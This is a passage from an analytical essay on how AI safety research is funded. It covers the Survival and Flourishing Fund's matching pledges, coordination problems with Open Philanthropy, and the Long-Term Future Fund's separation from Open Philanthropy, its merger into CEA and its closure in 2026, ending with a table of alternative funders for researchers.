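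SFF has a similar reason to wait. If Open Philanthropy offsets in full before an agreement and not at all afterwards, as the employee's principle allows, SFF's $200,000 adds to the project's total only if it comes after the agreement. Open Philanthropy also has a reason to wait, because SFF might fund the project without it. This is the giver's dilemma again, and the project can run out of money while each funder waits for the other. Under the halfway rule, the total is $600,000 whoever goes first, but only if Open Philanthropy also applies the rule after an agreement. It would then sometimes have to take back part of a promised grant, which is what people objected to in Linda's first version.

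The halfway rule also requires each funder to know what the other wants, and here the two apparently never spoke. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since made its wishes easier to see. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) sets out how much more its recommenders would have given beyond Tallinn's money, so that other donors can fund the rest.

### SFF's matching pledges

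In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began to offer some of its money as matching pledges, which a grantee can collect only by raising money elsewhere. The goals listed in SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* include having a predictable, cooperative relationship with other donors and deferring to them somewhat on how much a grantee should get. SFF's description does not connect the pledges with the 2024 dispute.

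Applicants to SFF can ask for a matching pledge. They set the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar, and the amount they hope to raise, and they pick one of four deadlines. They also name a baseline amount that they want as an ordinary grant. In SFF's example, an organisation asks for a $35,000 baseline and a 2-to-1 match on $50,000 of donations, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. If SFF awards it $100,000, it gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a pledge of $65,000. If SFF awards it $250,000, the pledge is capped at $100,000 and the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant. SFF deducts any speculation grant from the ordinary grant first and then from the pledge.

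SFF rewards applicants for accepting the condition. Its recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar to an organisation would be, and an algorithm uses those estimates to divide the money. For an organisation that asks for a pledge, the algorithm multiplies the estimates by

(expected value of the award, including outside money attributed to the pledge) ÷ (value of the award alone)

A lower matching rate raises this multiplier because each SFF dollar then comes with more outside money. The calculation allows for the chance that a grantee will not claim its whole pledge, but SFF does not mention any allowance for donors who would have given anyway. Under its terms, a gift can count even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and even if the donor does not know about the match. Organisations may therefore receive some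 of the extra weight for money they would have raised anyway.

A matching pledge gives the grantee a reason to disclose other grants instead of hiding them, since it has to send SFF its donation records to collect the match. It also gives donors a reason to give before the deadline. Donations from foundations count as well as those from individuals, so in the 2025 round, when Tallinn was the only funder, a grant from Open Philanthropy could have triggered a matching payment from him.

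Even so, a pledge does not stop another large funder from offsetting it. Suppose SFF had given the project in the example a $200,000 one-for-one pledge instead of a grant. Open Philanthropy could give $300,000, which would release SFF's $200,000 and bring the project to the intended $500,000. SFF's money would again have saved Open Philanthropy $200,000. Applicants can prevent this by excluding a large regular donor from the match, an option SFF suggests for those who want to broaden their support.

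The terms are less favorable to small fundraisers. SFF pays only if a grantee earns at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter, which takes $10,000 in donations at a one-for-one match but $40,000 at the lowest rate. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that models competition between AI developers, told donors that it had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any of the $26,000 pledged to it. The pledges are also not legally binding.

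The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83M, about a quarter of the round. Most applicants chose a one-for-one match, but four chose the lowest rate. One of the four, the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have to raise nearly $2.8M to collect $696,000. Other donors would have to give about $15.4M for all 29 pledges to be paid in full.

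For some organisations, nearly the whole award was conditional. PIBBSS, which supports AI safety researchers, was due $1,014,000, but $994,000 of that was a pledge, so it could count on only $20,000. The last deadlines passed on 30 September 2026. SFF's list shows how much was pledged but not how much was claimed, so it doesn't show whether the pledges attracted new donors or mostly made grantees' income less certain.

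The programme continued in 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made 39 pledges totalling about $9.0M in its main round. This was barely more than the year before, although the round had grown to $63.64M. Many of the 2026 grants combine Tallinn's money with money from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Open Philanthropy's main funder. SFF's terms exclude donations that come directly or indirectly from anyone funding the round. If that now includes Moskovitz, a grant from Coefficient Giving that uses his money would no longer release any of Tallinn's.

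## Whether AI safety grantees gained an independent funder

An organisation that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2023 could apply to SFF. A person who wanted $20,000 for six months of research had fewer options, and the LTFF was the obvious one. It took applications from anyone at any time, and Linch and calebp believed that EA Funds made more grants of under $300,000 than any other funder in effective altruism. Separating the LTFF from Open Philanthropy was supposed to give these applicants a second opinion on their work.

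### What separation was meant to do

In the EA Funds announcement of August 2023, Parikh hoped that small and medium-sized projects would depend less on a single funder. He also hoped that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which he thought would be good for Open Philanthropy as well. EA Funds would feel less beholden to it and could fund work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Zabel, too, wanted the funds to depend less on how Open Philanthropy judged them.

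Parikh's first hope was for more diverse perspectives among funders. When a reader asked how he would bring this about, he replied that he had no explicit plans to. He said the managers would make some decisions differently from Open Philanthropy but would not deliberately go against its views. The reader objected that this made the announcement a little misleading. Parikh thought that was fair and withdrew part of his answer. He said he would bear worldviews in mind when hiring, but was mostly looking for people with good judgement who were good at making grants. Linch and calebp also expected no large change in worldview, but they thought the funds would be a bit less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

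A second funder with the same values could still help applicants a lot if it judges projects independently. Suppose two such funders each reject 30% of good projects. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of good projects are rejected by both, compared with 30% if one funder simply follows the other.

The LTFF's managers sometimes followed Open Philanthropy, and not only because of money. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, explained in a comment on abergal (2023), *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal's farewell post, that managers had very little time and relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. They were also more likely to lean on Open Philanthropy's evaluation when a new organisation wanted a large budget. Kagan welcomed the separation but also wanted more full-time staff. Replacing a fixed grant with a match does not give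 managers more time, or help applicants who are unknown in both organisations' social circles. Parikh expected the change to take up some of EA Funds' time, because it would have to raise more money.

### A slow alternative

The LTFF had grown much faster than its staff. It received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, compared with 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Its managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. Bergal wrote that it had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", in which a single manager usually assessed an application and the chair gave it a second look.

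The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The mean, which Bergal calculated over the fund's whole history and called very unstable, was 54 days, so some people must have waited far longer. Bergal apologised and accepted a fair share of the blame, having pushed for the switch from three rounds a year to applications at any time. In a comment on the August announcement, the former head of AI Safety Support, a group that had helped people enter the field, wrote that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut the group down. The comment gave no details, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Parikh apologised for the bad experience and asked for feedback.

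The delays came up again in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, where Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) took questions from forum users. One user, Ryan Carey, pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks and typically in four. Carey agreed that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy and that the LTFF should probably get some money for the time being, but thought that people who wanted an alternative should look elsewhere if the fund could not manage the basics.

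Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. He thought the LTFF compared well, as it had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with mostly part-time staff. Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for charities, guessed that 80% of foundations took longer than two months. Oliver Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in applications over one to two years. Carey accepted that a temporary surge of that size could cause real trouble, but another user doubted that a surge lasting so long was temporary.

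The comparison with ordinary foundations is only partly reassuring, because a charity with other income can wait three months for an answer, while a researcher whose stipend has run out may have to take another job. Carey's complaint about the website is also valid regardless of how slow other funders were, and both Zhang and Parikh agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations.

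Carey's argument for looking elsewhere is weaker because there were few alternatives. Zhang recommended Manifund to donors who wanted something faster. But people had been talking about replacing the LTFF since he joined in early 2022, and he had become more pessimistic about the prospect.

### Would Open Philanthropy have funded the same people?

Grantees gained very little from a second funder if Open Philanthropy would have paid for the same projects anyway. An anonymous questioner asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the excellent projects that the LTFF could not afford. The answers are insiders' estimates, mostly from people who were raising money for the fund, though Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy.

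Bergal guessed that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to an Open Philanthropy programme. Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety research at the time, and only one person, Ajeya Cotra, made grants in that area full time. It found some individuals and research groups in other ways, and Bergal thought it might fund some of the MATS graduates. Habryka expected that if most LTFF grantees applied to Open Philanthropy, they would either wait many months or hear that nobody had time to assess them. Zhang roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams made about as many grants as the LTFF, but that each was 10 to 20 times as large.

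The LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, but this had helped less than one might expect. According to Parikh, Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing good applications that the LTFF could not fund. He was working on a system for sharing these applications so that Open Philanthropy could look at them if it wanted to.

The 10% figure measures who applied to both funders, not who could have won a grant from both. More people would have applied to Open Philanthropy if the LTFF had not existed, but Open Philanthropy had one person covering the whole technical field and probably could not have taken on many of them. So the LTFF was probably a real second chance for small technical projects in 2023.

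Open Philanthropy matched donations two for one, so most of the money a researcher received from an LTFF grant that winter probably came from Open Philanthropy, although other people had decided to award it.

There were also fewer grants available. The LTFF accepted 19% of applications and paid 141 grants from May 2023 to the end of March 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. It had funded about 30% of applications in the year to March 2023, according to Bergal's figures. The collapse of FTX was a major cause of the decline, and the match may well have kept the number of grants from falling further.

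### Two smaller funds, 2024 and 2025

Open Philanthropy's employees left the leadership of both funds as planned. Parikh ended up chairing the LTFF himself, while still running EA Funds.

The match did not lead to lasting Open Philanthropy support for the two funds' grants. In April 2025, calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025) stated in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Open Philanthropy did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking and that they did not expect this to change. By then, other donors paid for the two funds' grants, but the funds still relied on Open Philanthropy for operating costs.

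The LTFF also became much smaller. A 2026 digest of AI safety funders estimates that the fund gave away $3M in 2025, a quarter of its 2022 total. The estimate is rough because the fund had not published a grants report for a long time.

In late 2024, Zhang made a new case for the LTFF, arguing that most large funders would not make grants below a few hundred thousand dollars and that many avoided work that might embarrass them. He said the LTFF could also fund areas that other funders dropped for reasons unrelated to the areas' value. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, he noted, had recently announced that they would drop some areas for such reasons. At about $100,000 per person, $1M would support ten people for a year, and he would fund a mix of newcomers and established researchers. He thought the fund needed well over $1M to do its job.

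By this time Zhang wanted independence from AI companies and other big funders as well as from Open Philanthropy. AI companies employed many of the field's technical researchers, and someone hoping for a job at one of them might hesitate to criticise it. He also worried that the other big funders had investments in these companies or friends who ran them. He thought the LTFF was far from a sufficient counterweight, but better than none.

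A reader wondered whether the LTFF should make career grants, since Open Philanthropy had its own programme for people at that stage and the LTFF might do more good by exploring what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund. That division of labour makes sense if the aim is to fund as many good projects as possible. But it would leave most newcomers dependent on one funder, and reducing that dependence was one of Parikh's original aims.

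The EAIF is the best example of a fund doing what the separation was meant to allow. In the spring of 2025, EA Funds reported that more organisations were turning to the EAIF because Open Philanthropy had stepped back from some areas. The fund gave $393,510 to one of them, an established programme whose alumni had published AI alignment papers at leading conferences. Within a few months, the programme had gone from having no pressing need for money to being short of it. These organisations usually had at least one other funder, so they might have survived without the EAIF. Some of the money it gave them may also have been left over from Open Philanthropy's match.

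### A new host

Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), was closing down in 2025. The two projects decided to leave as one organisation, with a target date of 1 July. EA Funds had only two full-time employees and complicated legal obligations in several countries, and calebp and colleagues thought EA Funds had the best chance of surviving inside CEA. Because of the move, successful applicants would receive no money in June or July.

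The merged organisation expected Open Philanthropy, one of CEA's funders, to keep paying for EA Funds' operations through its support for CEA. CEA said it wanted others to pay a larger share of operating costs. Donations to each fund remained reserved for that fund's grants, and Open Philanthropy added no new restrictions.

The merger raised a new worry about independence, because a fund inside CEA might be less willing to support projects that compete with CEA. Parikh and his co-authors admitted they could not entirely rule out this bias, but they thought stability was worth the risk.

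### Why the LTFF closed

On 11 August 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF was closing. Parikh explained that he and the other current managers had decided to step back. Donors had trusted them in particular to choose the grants, he said, so handing the fund's name to a new team would have given that team a reputation it had not earned.

He gave several reasons for stepping back. Grantmaking inside CEA worked best with full-time staff, but he thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop a deep understanding of the work they fund. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time doing such work, and they now had other projects that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons. Parikh also noted that other funders had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes, which had been rare when the LTFF began in 2017.

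The remaining reason was legal. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, and such grants created the most legal trouble or reputational risk for CEA. Over time he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought this choice was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it himself.

This resembles what had worried him in 2023, when some managers gave Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than he thought necessary. Both times, people at the fund adjusted their choices to suit an institution they relied on. CEA had a stronger claim to influence than a donor because it was legally responsible for each grant, but an applicant with an unusual project could lose out in either case.

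The LTFF had about $3.7M left. Its managers planned to give about $2.8M to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining money, about $0.9M, would start the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at CEA for early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI. The first money for its grants therefore came from the LTFF's donors, and the new fund has to raise the rest. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full time, with Parikh as an adviser. The EA Funds launch announcement does not name a funder for the team's salaries. If CEA pays them from its general budget, Coefficient Giving may be covering part of them.

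### Where a researcher can apply now

The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations. An individual who wants a small grant for AI safety work can apply to at least four other places.

| Source | What it offers | Who decides | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000; always open | Staff at CEA | The LTFF's donors at first, then new donors |
| Lightcone Commons | Grants to individuals, companies and charities, in rounds about every three months | Funders, who choose which evaluators to follow | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the LTFF and others |
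| Manifund's regranting | Quick grants from people with their own budgets | Individual regrantors, of whom there were 13 in 2025 | Manifund's donors |
| BlueDot Impact | Fast grants for individuals and new projects | BlueDot Impact | Its own budget; Coefficient Giving is among its donors |

Lightcone Commons expected to give away $15M to $25M in its first round, several times what the LTFF gave away in all of 2025. To address the problem that divided Open Philanthropy and SFF, it has a rule that funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one has $10M to give and another has $2M, the smaller funder pays a sixth, so neither can leave the other to pay the full cost.

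Someone starting out nominally has more choice of funders than in 2023, and several different groups could approve a grant, but their money comes from less varied sources. Moskovitz, for example, helps fund both Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons. Manifund expects a lot of new money from people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and is asking regrantors who work at AI companies to help fund their own budgets. That money would make grantees less reliant on Coefficient Giving, but would do little to provide the counterweight to AI companies that Zhang hoped for.

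Grantees may still need the dominant funder to grow beyond a first grant. Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution and received $160M from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant up to then. Manifund chose this example to attract donors, so it is hardly typical, but it shows how a small funder can give a project time to develop until a large one wants to support it.

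### The missing evaluations

None of this shows whether the LTFF's managers chose better or worse projects than Open Philanthropy would have. In their 2023 appeal, Linch and calebp said they were working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants from both funds, partly to compare them with Open Philanthropy's. There is no sign that these evaluations were published. In January 2024, the EAIF still reviewed past grants only through a short form for grantees after six months and a check on past results when someone asked for more money.

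Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* is the nearest substitute for a study of what the LTFF's grants achieved, but it only checked how the fund chose them. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, spent about ten working days on each fund or evaluator. It recommended the LTFF because the fund had strong applicants, a decent selection process and a need for money, but wanted it to document its reasons for grants better and answer applicants faster. It found no clear reason to prefer the LTFF to a similar fund at Longview, or the reverse.

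Giving What We Can later planned to evaluate both funds again, but by 2026 both were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to judge.
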